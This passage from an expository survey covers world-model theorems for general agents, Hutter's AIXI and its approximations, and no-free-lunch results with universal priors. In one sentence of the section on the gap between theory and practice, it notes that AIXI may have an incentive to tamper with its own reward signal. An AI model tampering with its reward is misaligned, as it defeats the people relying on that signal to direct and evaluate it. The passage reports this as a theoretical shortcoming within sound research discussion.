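More experience reduced the error at every depth. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference, probably because deeper queries only reproduce the agent's picture of the environment more exactly, including its mistakes. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for any agent. The method still worked when the agents did well on average.

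However, all of these agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The recovery method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that researchers can reconstruct one from behaviour alone. It doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit model would contain an implicit one. The environment was also tiny, whereas the house with thirty true-or-false facts would have more than 10¹⁸ possible transitions for each action.

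### Randomness, hidden states and changed environments

Real agents rarely see the whole state of their environment, and many make some choices at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below 50%. Otherwise, the agent could toss a coin to choose between beeping and flashing. It would then succeed at least half as often as the best policy, whatever the value of k, and nothing could be inferred from its choices. The error bound is also looser. For δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5 at depth 51, it is about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that never randomises.

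Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, at least for agents that don't randomise. The robot might have to choose between slipping on a single turn and making several turns in a row without slipping. If it slips on 30% of turns, three clean turns are more likely than one slip (34% against 30%), but four clean turns are less likely (24%). If an optimal robot chooses three clean turns over one slip, but one slip over four clean turns, its probability of slipping must be between about 28% and 32%. With goals of this kind, the error also shrinks faster as depth increases. These goals are still not normal household tasks, but they make the theorem's idea of a general agent less demanding.

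The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state of the environment, so a robot with a covered camera could achieve one without ever knowing it had. The goals also have no deadline, so a robot wandering at random will eventually reach any state it needs. After its first action, it can do no better than wander, and it only has to judge correctly which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The result also fails if the goals refer to what the robot observes. A robot whose camera always shows the same picture could achieve every achievable goal about pictures without knowing anything about the house. It is an open question which parts of the environment an agent must know in that case.

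Coping with a changed environment requires a different kind of knowledge from coping with a new goal. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues compare this result with their own. Suppose that smoke in the kitchen sets off an alarm within a single time step. As long as the house works the same way, a robot that knows how likely smoke and alarm are to occur together can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. But if someone takes the battery out of the alarm, a robot that thinks alarms cause smoke will wrongly expect the kitchen to be free of smoke.

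Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A general agent has to do both, so it needs more than a table of probabilities for one unchanging house.

### One model or many

Together, these theorems give good reason to think that an agent can't be competent at a wide range of long tasks without predictive knowledge of its environment. Richens and colleagues go further and argue that this removes a key motivation for training agents without explicit models, since nobody can avoid learning a model. They see it as a reason to favour architectures that have one. But the theorem holds for any architecture, so someone who trains an agent without an explicit model could equally take it as reassurance that the agent will learn an implicit one if it becomes competent enough. Which approach works better is an engineering question. Richens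 and colleagues also caution that the theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses the information in its policy to plan.

The theorem also does not imply that the agent has a single model. The recovery method estimates one probability at a time, using only the actions the agent takes for each goal. Suppose two robots have the same policy, but one runs on a single large neural network and the other has a separate module for each room. The method would recover the same table from both.

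Current systems store predictive knowledge in many ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes some that predict future observations, such as camera images, others that predict a compressed representation of them, and "world-action models" that combine predicting events with choosing actions. Zhu notes that choosing an action, predicting its result and working out which action led to a given result all use the same joint probabilities of actions and observations, so they don't require separate models. But Zhu also allows for separate models of different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, and the theorems are compatible with either arrangement.

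The theorems also do not cover how an agent gets its knowledge. In the proof by Richens and colleagues, the robot's first action must already reflect how often its wheels slip. A robot that had just arrived in an unfamiliar house would have to guess, even if it were good at learning. It might slip a few times before it knew which alternative to choose, and how quickly it learned would depend on its prior and its learning rule.

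## Does the AIXI theory already specify a general agent?

Unlike the theorems about world models, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formula for an ideal general agent, includes a prior for an agent entering an unfamiliar environment and a rule for learning from what happens there. The formula combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with decision theory, which finds the best action for an agent that already knows the relevant probabilities.

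In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) imagines that computing power is unlimited. Playing perfect chess would then be trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has defined these problems exactly. He offers AIXI as the missing definition.

### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and return the resulting observations and rewards. One program might simulate an empty room, and another a house full of people whose habits change. The theory assumes that some program describes the environment correctly, but it doesn't require the program to be simple, the environment to stay the same, or mistakes to be reversible. Genewein and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning frameworks assume much more.

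A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. In the programming languages that the theory uses, no program is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most 1. The result is a universal prior, in which every computable environment gets some weight and those with shorter programs get more. (A program's length depends on the language, so the prior does too.)

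Suppose the household robot passes a lamp in the hall every morning and has only two hypotheses about it. A 10-bit program simulates a lamp that has a 50% chance of being on each morning, and a 13-bit program simulates one that is on every other morning. Real programs would be longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, so the robot starts with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the random lamp.

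If the lamp then alternates, the 13-bit program predicts every observation with certainty, while the 10-bit program, which treats the lamp as random, gives each one a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the 10-bit program halve every morning.

| Mornings observed | Odds, random to alternating | Probability that the next morning fits the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 56% |
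| 1 | 4 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 83% |
| 10 | 1 to 128 | 99.6% |

The last column averages the two hypotheses' predictions using their current weights, so the robot never has to choose one. If the lamp broke the pattern on the fifth morning, the alternating hypothesis's weight would immediately drop to zero. AIXI would still consider longer programs, such as one in which the lamp alternates except on Sundays.

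AIXI does not need random programs. A deterministic program that reproduces a random-looking record has to contain the record, so it grows by one bit every morning. After three mornings it is 13 bits long, the same length as the alternating program, and the odds between the two are even again.

Predicting with this weighted mixture of all programs is called Solomonoff induction, and there is a limit on how much worse it can predict than any single program in the mixture. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) measures errors by log loss, which adds up how surprising each observation was. An observation predicted with probability one half adds one bit to the loss, and one predicted with probability one quarter adds two. The mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a hypothesis with weight w gives it, so its total loss can exceed that hypothesis's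 loss by at most log₂(1/w), which is 13 bits for the alternating lamp. This holds however long the sequence is, even if an adversary chooses it. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a similar bound for an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

### Planning with the mixture

Predictions alone don't tell the robot what to do. AIXI chooses its action at step k of a lifetime of m steps as follows, where each step starts with an action:

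aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible future, it adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce both the agent's past and that future, then multiplies the sum by that future's total reward. It then works backwards from the last step to the present, averaging over the environment's possible moves and taking the best action at each of the agent's moves. Perfect play in chess is defined backwards in the same way, except that the opponent's best move replaces the average.

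Averages and maxima alternate because the agent will know more when it makes its later choices. This gives information a value. In a standard test problem called Tiger, an agent faces two doors. Opening one earns 10 points, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the right door 85% of the time. If the agent opens a door at random, it expects to lose 45 points. If it opens one after listening once, it still expects to lose 6.5. If it listens twice and hears the same thing both times, it can be 97% sure, and opening a door is worth about 6.7 points. An agent that plans with AIXI's formula therefore listens first. It needs no separate rule for exploring, and it stops when it no longer expects to gain enough from what it might learn.

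### What AIXI's optimality means

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the expectation covers all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This follows from AIXI's definition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy for this weighted mixture of environments.

Legg and Hutter turned the same quantity into a measure of intelligence in 2007. The score of a policy π is

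Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 10-bit environment counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. A specialist that earns 0.9 in one 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere therefore beats an agent that earns 0.7 there and in a single 13-bit environment. It loses to an agent that earns 0.7 there and in eight 13-bit environments. Breadth pays because there are so many environments.

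AIXI has the highest possible score on the measure, but calling it the most intelligent agent therefore only restates the definition. The claim is informative only if the measure captures what people mean by intelligence. In 2003 Hutter firmly believed that a closely related ranking of agents captured this meaning. But he presented AIXI's "universal optimality" only as a claim he expected to be true, because it was hard even to say what a proof should show.

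No agent, including AIXI, can earn the best possible reward in every environment, as the two-door example showed (Hutter calls his version "heaven and hell"). Hutter did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But this property is weak, because if the two environments in the door example are the only ones, an agent that always goes left has it, and so does one that always goes right.

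Irreversible mistakes are a practical problem too. Hutter points out that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, before it can learn about batteries. He concludes that a robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities to survive.

Even when mistakes are harmless, learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict. In another of Hutter's examples, which works like a combination lock, only one action is right, and the agent learns nothing from a wrong one except that it was wrong. If the code has 20 bits, any agent may need more than a million attempts. An agent can receive almost no reward during this search and still predict the results of its actions almost perfectly, because "the lock will stay shut" is correct for every attempt but the last. The guarantee on AIXI's predictions therefore holds throughout.

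The guarantees are better for narrower classes of environments. Hutter showed that if some policy eventually earns as much per step, in every environment of a class, as an agent that knew the environment from the start, then an agent that plans with a mixture over that class does too. This applies, for example, to some classes in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. In the class of all computable environments, an agent that stops exploring may never discover better options. A 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter, which Kim and Lee cite, implies that every agent that never acts at random, including AIXI, faces some environments in this class where it never settles within a quarter of the maximum return of the best it could still achieve.

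AIXI specifies an agent in the sense that its formula determines every action once someone has chosen the universal machine, the possible actions and observations, and the length of the agent's life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. It is less clear whether AIXI is the ideal agent, because it is best only on average, and that average depends on the prior.

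### Why no computer can run it

AIXI's weights can't be computed exactly, because they depend on which programs reproduce everything the agent has observed. Running every program wouldn't settle this, since some run forever without printing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify every program that never finishes. Suppose a short program has matched every observation so far but has run for a billion steps without predicting the next one. It might print a prediction at the next step or never, and the correct prediction depends on which. Ignoring long programs doesn't solve the problem, because short ones can also run forever. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* concludes that no good approximation to the mixture is computable either.

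Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the first paper on AIXI, named this problem as the theory's major drawback. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and keep revising its answer. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable because these revisions eventually settle on the right action, but nobody can tell when they have. For an agent with an infinite future, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states limit-computability only for a version of AIXI that comes within a small margin of the best value.

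The theory deliberately ignores computing time and considers only how much evidence an agent needs. For example, if AIXI had an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it, it would need almost no further evidence to read the message. A short program can find the key's prime factors by trying every possibility, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. Hutter regards this separation of evidence from computing time as one of the main insights that made an elegant theory possible. It also means that the theory alone doesn't distinguish usable designs from useless ones.

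### AIXItl and the Monte Carlo version

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t time steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXItl first searches all possible mathematical proofs up to some length and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate the reward. At every step, it then runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

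Hutter proved that, by this standard, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that comes with such a proof. If a program with human-level abilities met the conditions, AIXItl would have those abilities too. But each action takes time on the order of t · 2^l. With programs limited to 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, each action would take 40 trillion years even if each program ran for only a billionth of a second. The search for proofs beforehand normally takes far longer. The theorem also doesn't cover a program that acts well but can't justify its actions with provable claims. Hutter concedes that AIXItl seems to move the problem to a different level rather than provide a practical solution.

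Veness and colleagues built the first version that could run on an ordinary computer. To do so, they replaced both halves of the formula.

For learning, they used a much smaller class of models, called prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of an observation from a limited number of the most recent bits. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, can average over all trees up to a certain depth exactly and with little computation, and gives simpler trees more weight. In their tests, the trees used at most the 96 most recent bits.

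For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the most promising ones, because the full calculation was infeasible. Their version of Pacman has four actions and 65,536 possible observations, so looking only four steps ahead would mean considering about 5 × 10²¹ futures, even without counting different rewards. The agent sampled 500 futures instead.

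The same agent learned several small games without knowing their rules. The table gives the experience and search time it used to come close to optimal play in five of them.

| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per step | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese, seeing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Tiger, but the agent must sit to listen and stand to open a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
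| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

It matched or beat two rival learning algorithms in all eight small games. But in most of them, a much simpler planner using the same learned model did as well or nearly as well. The exception was the longer Tiger game, where the simpler planner lost 0.97 points per step. Veness and colleagues suspect that learning an accurate model mattered more in their games than planning several steps ahead.

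Pacman was the hardest test, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could see only the walls around it and had limited information about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

In 2012 Hutter called this a practical breakthrough that had muted the criticism that his subject was only a theory. The results show that the formula can inspire a working agent. But half a million steps is a lot of practice for a game as simple as noughts and crosses, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. The agent also lost AIXI's ability to work out when exploring is worthwhile, which is one of the theory's most attractive features. It could plan only a few steps ahead, so they had to make it act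 at random some of the time. And the prediction guarantee now applied only to environments that small trees can predict well, so the agent was general only in a very narrow sense.

### Universal agents that don't search ahead

In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI as a simpler way to reach the same ideal. It replaces AIXI's search over future actions with a prediction of what the agent will do. Like AIXI, it keeps a mixture over environments, but it also keeps one over the policies it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

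Suppose the household robot is deciding whether to start washing the kitchen floor. AIXI assumes that it will finish if finishing is best. Self-AIXI would predict from its past behavior whether it will finish, so if it usually stopped halfway, it would expect a wet floor and no reward. As its choices improve, its predictions of its later choices also improve. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan similarly, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

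Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but only under extra assumptions. Its mixture over policies must include the policy it follows. This "grain of truth" condition is awkward because that policy depends on the mixture. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to collect the right data about its environment. Although Self-AIXI has a model of itself, it doesn't treat itself as part of its environment.

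Kim and Lee went further in February 2026 with AIQI, which has no model of the environment. For each action, it directly predicts the total reward over the next H steps, using a mixture of predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. The agent learns the total that followed an action only H steps later. Kim and Lee therefore enter these totals in its record only at intervals of at least H steps, so that it always has the last total before it has to predict the next.

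Under a grain of truth condition, they proved that AIQI eventually comes as close as its designer likes to the best reward it can still achieve, which AIXI doesn't always do. They also proved a similar result for Self-AIXI without some of the assumptions that Catt and colleagues needed. However, this standard ignores reward that the agent has already made impossible to get. A robot that keeps acting at random might eventually drive down the stairs and break. It would then meet the standard perfectly, because no policy could earn anything from that point on.

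AIQI is consistent with the theorem that general agents contain world models, because the theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals, and AIQI only has to predict one kind of reward. If AIQI became good enough at a wide range of goals set for it while it was running, the theorem would apply to it too.

AIQI and Self-AIXI strengthen the specification claim by suggesting that the ideal doesn't depend on one method of planning. They do little to support the construction claim. Kim and Lee ran experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI, but the standard way to meet the grain of truth condition uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult it.

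### Large sequence predictors as approximations

These agents rely mainly on prediction, which large language models also learn to do. Genewein and colleagues use this to connect AIXI to current AI. They cite Grau-Moya and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that training a large network to minimise log loss could in principle approach universal prediction. They also cite a second 2026 paper led by Genewein, which treats training on internet text as a limited approximation to universal compression.

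For example, suppose engineers train a network on many lamp records, eight in nine from random lamps and one in nine from alternating lamps. After three mornings that fit the alternating pattern, the network minimises its average loss by predicting a 75% chance that the pattern continues. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, although nobody has programmed the rule into the network. If the records instead came from randomly chosen programs of every kind, the ideal prediction would be Solomonoff's.

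A real network would only approximate this ideal. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor slightly worse than the mixture. Its extra error is small when averaged over environments according to the prior, but can be much larger in an environment with a low prior probability. For example, an average extra loss of 0.01 bits could come from an extra loss of about 82 bits in one environment with a prior probability of 1 in 8,192, if the predictor matched the mixture everywhere else. This is a serious weakness in a general agent, which has to cope with environments its designers didn't foresee.

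It is also uncertain whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Internet text is not the output of random programs, and training may not reach the lowest possible loss. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison, and argues that AI won't improve itself without limit unless it can construct symbolic models. Genewein and colleagues describe their own arguments as neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current models still have clear limitations in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They also leave open how closely the planning that developers add to language models, through training or extra software, resembles the planning half of AIXI.

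Other researchers give up universality to get guarantees for algorithms that people can run. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) calls Solomonoff induction the gold standard for prediction without specialised knowledge but completely unsuitable for practical use. The paper develops predictors for narrower classes of sequences, with proven limits on their mistakes and, in some cases, a running time that grows only slightly faster than the length of the sequence.

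### The gap between theory and practice

Hutter and Legg both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, so its account of the theory's shortcomings comes from people who want the theory to succeed. The paper acknowledges that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Brute-force approximations improve with more computing power, but the power needed for each further gain grows very rapidly. Replacing the universal prior with a "speed prior", which favours programs that run fast, makes the agent computable but still impractical.

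Some shortcomings would remain even with unlimited computing power. AIXI isn't computable, so it isn't among its own hypotheses, and it can't represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to address this. AIXI also takes its reward signal as given, so it may have an incentive to tamper with that signal.

Genewein and colleagues also object that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. A method made for a particular set of tasks, such as a large network, may do better on them than AIXI would. Given the same training data, AIXI is guaranteed to overtake that method eventually as the set of tasks broadens, but a household robot doesn't need to perform well in worlds without houses. Designers could restrict the hypotheses to worlds like ours, but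 they would have to make strong assumptions about what our world is like. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The data would then largely take the place of the universal prior.

They expect engineers may build superintelligent AI before anyone has unified the theory with practice. Hutter had already separated the two in 2003. Many researchers believe that intelligence is a combination of methods and knowledge that a few formulas cannot capture. Hutter disagreed in theory, because he thought AIXI was simple and seemed to meet every need. In practice, he agreed to the extent that designers should include special-purpose algorithms from the start, probably many of them, to reduce computation.

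## Can one set of starting assumptions suit every environment?

The claim that AIXI is the ideal general agent depends on its universal prior, which gives more weight to environments that short programs can describe. The no free lunch theorems seem to rule out any such all-purpose prior, because they show that all algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, about learning, in 1996, and he and William Macready added theorems about search in 1997.

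### Two lamps in a hall

Suppose the household robot enters a hall with two lamps. It sees whether the first is on and must predict whether the second is. Four halls are possible, and the table shows how three prediction rules do in each.

| First lamp | Second lamp | "Same as the first" | "Opposite" | "Always on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| On | On | Right | Wrong | Right |
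| Off | On | Wrong | Right | Right |
| On | Off | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each rule is right in two of the four halls. The only other rule, "always off", is too, so every rule scores 50% if the halls are equally likely. But suppose the two halls with matching lamps have a probability of 3/8 each, and the other two have 1/8 each. Then "same as the first" scores 75% and "opposite" scores 25%.

More experience does not help if all possibilities still count equally. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine predicting each morning whether the porridge will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes zero mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history.

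Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he never meant to claim that all problems really are equally likely. An algorithm's expected score is

Σ{f} P(f) · S(f)

where P(f) is the probability of problem f and S(f) is the algorithm's score on it. P depends only on the world and S only on the algorithm, so an algorithm does well if the two are "aligned". Anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is therefore assuming something about P. For example, scientists often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means keeping the one that did best on data held back from training. Over all possible problems, keeping the one that did worst would succeed just as often. Nobody would do this, but Wolpert points out that nobody has formalised the assumption that makes it a bad idea.

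Uneven probabilities alone aren't enough. If the first lamp is usually off, but the second is on half the time whether the first is on or off, every rule still scores 50%. If halls where the two lamps differ were more likely, "opposite" would score best. The prior has to favour a pattern that connects what the agent has seen with what it hasn't, and the environment has to have that pattern.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving all possibilities equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next lamp is then a coin toss however many the robot has seen. They think Wolpert needs to justify this assumption. But they accept a weaker result that doesn't need it, which is that any algorithm whose predictions depend on data alone does badly in some situations where another does well. They cite Gordon Belot's proof, for several kinds of computable predictor, that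 every such predictor has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other situations too. So no computable predictor is best, although some are better than others.

### Do real environments share regularities?

A general agent therefore needs environments that share regularities, and a prior that favours those regularities. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data meets this condition because it is compressible. A dataset's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500 million has a program at least 30 bits shorter than itself, so if all datasets were equally likely, almost none would contain a pattern worth learning. But most of the real datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tested compressed well.

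The researchers also tested whether a learner made for one domain suits others. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into images and trained neural networks designed for vision on them. The networks learned to make predictions even though the tables had no spatial structure, and the researchers proved guarantees that accounted for most of this performance. In another experiment, the 2020 language model GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to number sequences with simple descriptions, and untrained networks with random parameters had a similar bias.

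This is good evidence that one kind of learner can work in many domains, but weaker evidence about environments in general, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

Landgrebe and Smith (2021) take the opposite view in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*. They argue that animals, conversations and city streets keep producing new elements and new kinds of interaction, so no sample of past behaviour is representative. They concluded that machines could never learn to hold long, spontaneous conversations as people do. Language models have since made that conclusion very hard to defend. They identify a real risk for an agent whose environment changes, but partial regularities have proved far more useful than they expected.

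Goldblum and colleagues argue that a procedure that tries many methods and keeps the best is itself a single learner, and that choosing among the methods only slightly weakens the guarantee on its error rate. They are replying to the common view that the no free lunch theorems show each problem needs its own specially designed method. Suppose an engineer tests one model on 10,000 held-back examples. A standard bound implies, with 99% confidence, that its true error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above its measured one. If the engineer instead tests 1,000 models on those examples and picks the best, the margin grows to 2.4 points. This assumes future examples come from the same source as the held-back ones, which may not be true for a robot in an unfamiliar house.

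### How far a preference for simplicity goes

The universal prior is the most ambitious answer to the no free lunch theorems because it favours every kind of computable pattern. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it as assuming only that the environment has some structure, without specifying which type. Wolpert replies that this is still a choice of prior, so it doesn't refute his theorems. Both points seem right. The universal prior does make an assumption, but a much weaker one than engineers usually build in.

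The universal prior gives a smaller advantage than one might expect. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that some algorithm beats guessing when the universal prior generates the problems, but they call this result "extremely weak". A learner that prefers simple rules also needs suitable data. They give the example of the sixteen four-digit binary numbers, each labelled with its first digit. If a learner sees only the eight that start with 0, the simplest rule is probably "the label is always 0", which is wrong for all the others. Choosing the examples at random largely avoids this problem, but an agent's examples aren't random because they depend on where it goes and what it tries.

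*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) studies algorithms that search for a function's highest value by checking one point at a time. Under the universal prior, some algorithms find this value faster on average than others, provided there are enough points to search. But even with the best algorithm, the average number of checks grows in proportion to the number of points.

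Some simple functions are hard to search. In a "needle in a haystack" function, every point has value 0 except one, which has value 1. Hutter's combination lock is a problem of this kind. With a million points, any algorithm needs about 500,000 checks on average if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere. Yet the function is simple, because a program for it only has to state where the needle is. That takes about 20 bits, compared with about a million bits for a random list of a million zeros and ones.

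With N points, each of the N needle functions has a weight of roughly c/N for some constant c, so their total weight stays at about c however large N gets. If c were one in a thousand, a search through a million points would take at least 500 checks on average, and a search through a billion would take at least 500,000. Everitt and colleagues note that the real constant may be far smaller. For a search program 100 bits long, one of their bounds has a constant of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to matter in practice. Their result mainly shows that a function that is simple to describe is not necessarily easy to act on.

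### The prior depends on the programming language

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. In the earlier example of a single lamp, the random lamp's program was three bits shorter than the alternating lamp's, so the robot favoured the random lamp by 8 to 1. Somebody could design a language in which the alternating lamp's program is three bits shorter instead. A second robot using that language would start with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the alternating lamp. If the lamp did alternate, the first robot would need six mornings to reach the odds at which the second one started.

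For prediction, the extra loss from using a different language always has a limit like this. If an interpreter for language A takes 100 bits in language B, then any program in A has an equivalent in B that is at most 100 bits longer. A predictor that uses B will have a total log loss at most 100 bits higher than one that uses A, even if both run forever. This result, a version of the invariance theorem, is why many researchers treat the choice of language as a detail. The choice matters more when data is scarce. Lattimore and Hutter note that even their sixteen-number example doesn't hold exactly for every language.

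No such theorem is known for AIXI. A predictor learns the right answer after every mistake, so a finite number of extra mistakes hardly matters in the long run. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly expects a door to lead to disaster, it may never open the door and find out. Leike and Hutter showed how severe this problem can be.

### Priors that make AIXI useless

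*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) first constructs a language that leaves AIXI with no preferences. Suppose the agent has two actions and lives for m steps. Every program in this language begins with m bits, one for each step, which determine whether to swap the two actions at that step. For every program that rewards one action at a given step, an equally long program rewards the other. Nothing the agent learns at one step helps it predict the next swap, so every policy is optimal. The language is artificial, however. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

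Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, is more worrying. It works for any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "stay in the hall". Suppose this earns the household robot 0.2 per step, while cleaning the kitchen would earn it 0.9. The prior combines an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, with one special environment, ν:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the robot stays in the hall, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. If the robot ever leaves, ν gives it zero reward forever. With ε = 0.1, ν has ten times the weight of ξ, so the robot is 91% sure that leaving would end its rewards. Even if ξ predicted the maximum reward of 1 per step after leaving, the robot would expect only about 0.09 per step. It therefore stays as long as it expects more than 0.1 from staying. Experience in the hall never changes these beliefs, because ν and ξ make the same predictions there.

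This robot would be an excellent predictor. Since ξ has a weight of 0.05 in the new mixture, the robot's total log loss is at most 4.3 bits higher than if it used ξ alone. So two priors can be almost equally good for prediction even when one of them leads to ruinous actions.

The intelligence measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 has the same weakness, because it weights environments by the universal prior. Suppose AIXI uses one language and the measure uses another, which gives 99% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter showed that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some language.

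They also proved that Pareto optimality, which Hutter had established for AIXI, is trivial because every policy has it. To do better than a given policy in some environment, another policy has to act differently at some point. Some computable environment gives the same observations and rewards up to that point, then gives maximum reward forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and no reward if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in every environment.

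Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Their results don't apply in every setting. An agent that cares only about its next reward still succeeds at prediction tasks, because no threat of later punishment can deter it. Hutter's guarantee for some classes of environments with reversible mistakes also still holds if the agent looks further and further ahead.

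### Bennett's alternative to simplicity

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the problem is using simplicity at all. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) describes an agent as software, an interpreter that turns the software into behaviour, and an environment that determines whether the behaviour succeeds. A different interpreter can turn the same software into different behaviour, so the software's length can't guarantee success. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) calls complexity "a property of form, not function". For example, whether a lamp's alternation between on and off counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, even though the lamp's behaviour stays the same.

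Bennett proposes that an agent should prefer the weakest hypothesis that is sufficient for its task. Suppose the household robot has seen people put kitchen cups in the cupboard. "Kitchen cups go in the cupboard" and "cups go in the cupboard" both fit what it has seen. The second is weaker, in roughly Bennett's sense, because it has one fewer condition and covers more situations. "Things go somewhere" is weaker still, but it isn't sufficient, because the robot couldn't use it to decide where to put a cup. In a language with a short word for "kitchen cup" and only a long phrase for "cup", the narrower rule would be the shortest, and a robot that preferred the shortest rule would have no rule for a cup in the bedroom. A robot using Bennett's criterion would still choose the broader rule. The criterion is also computable if the agent has a finite vocabulary, since a computer can count the cases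 each hypothesis covers.

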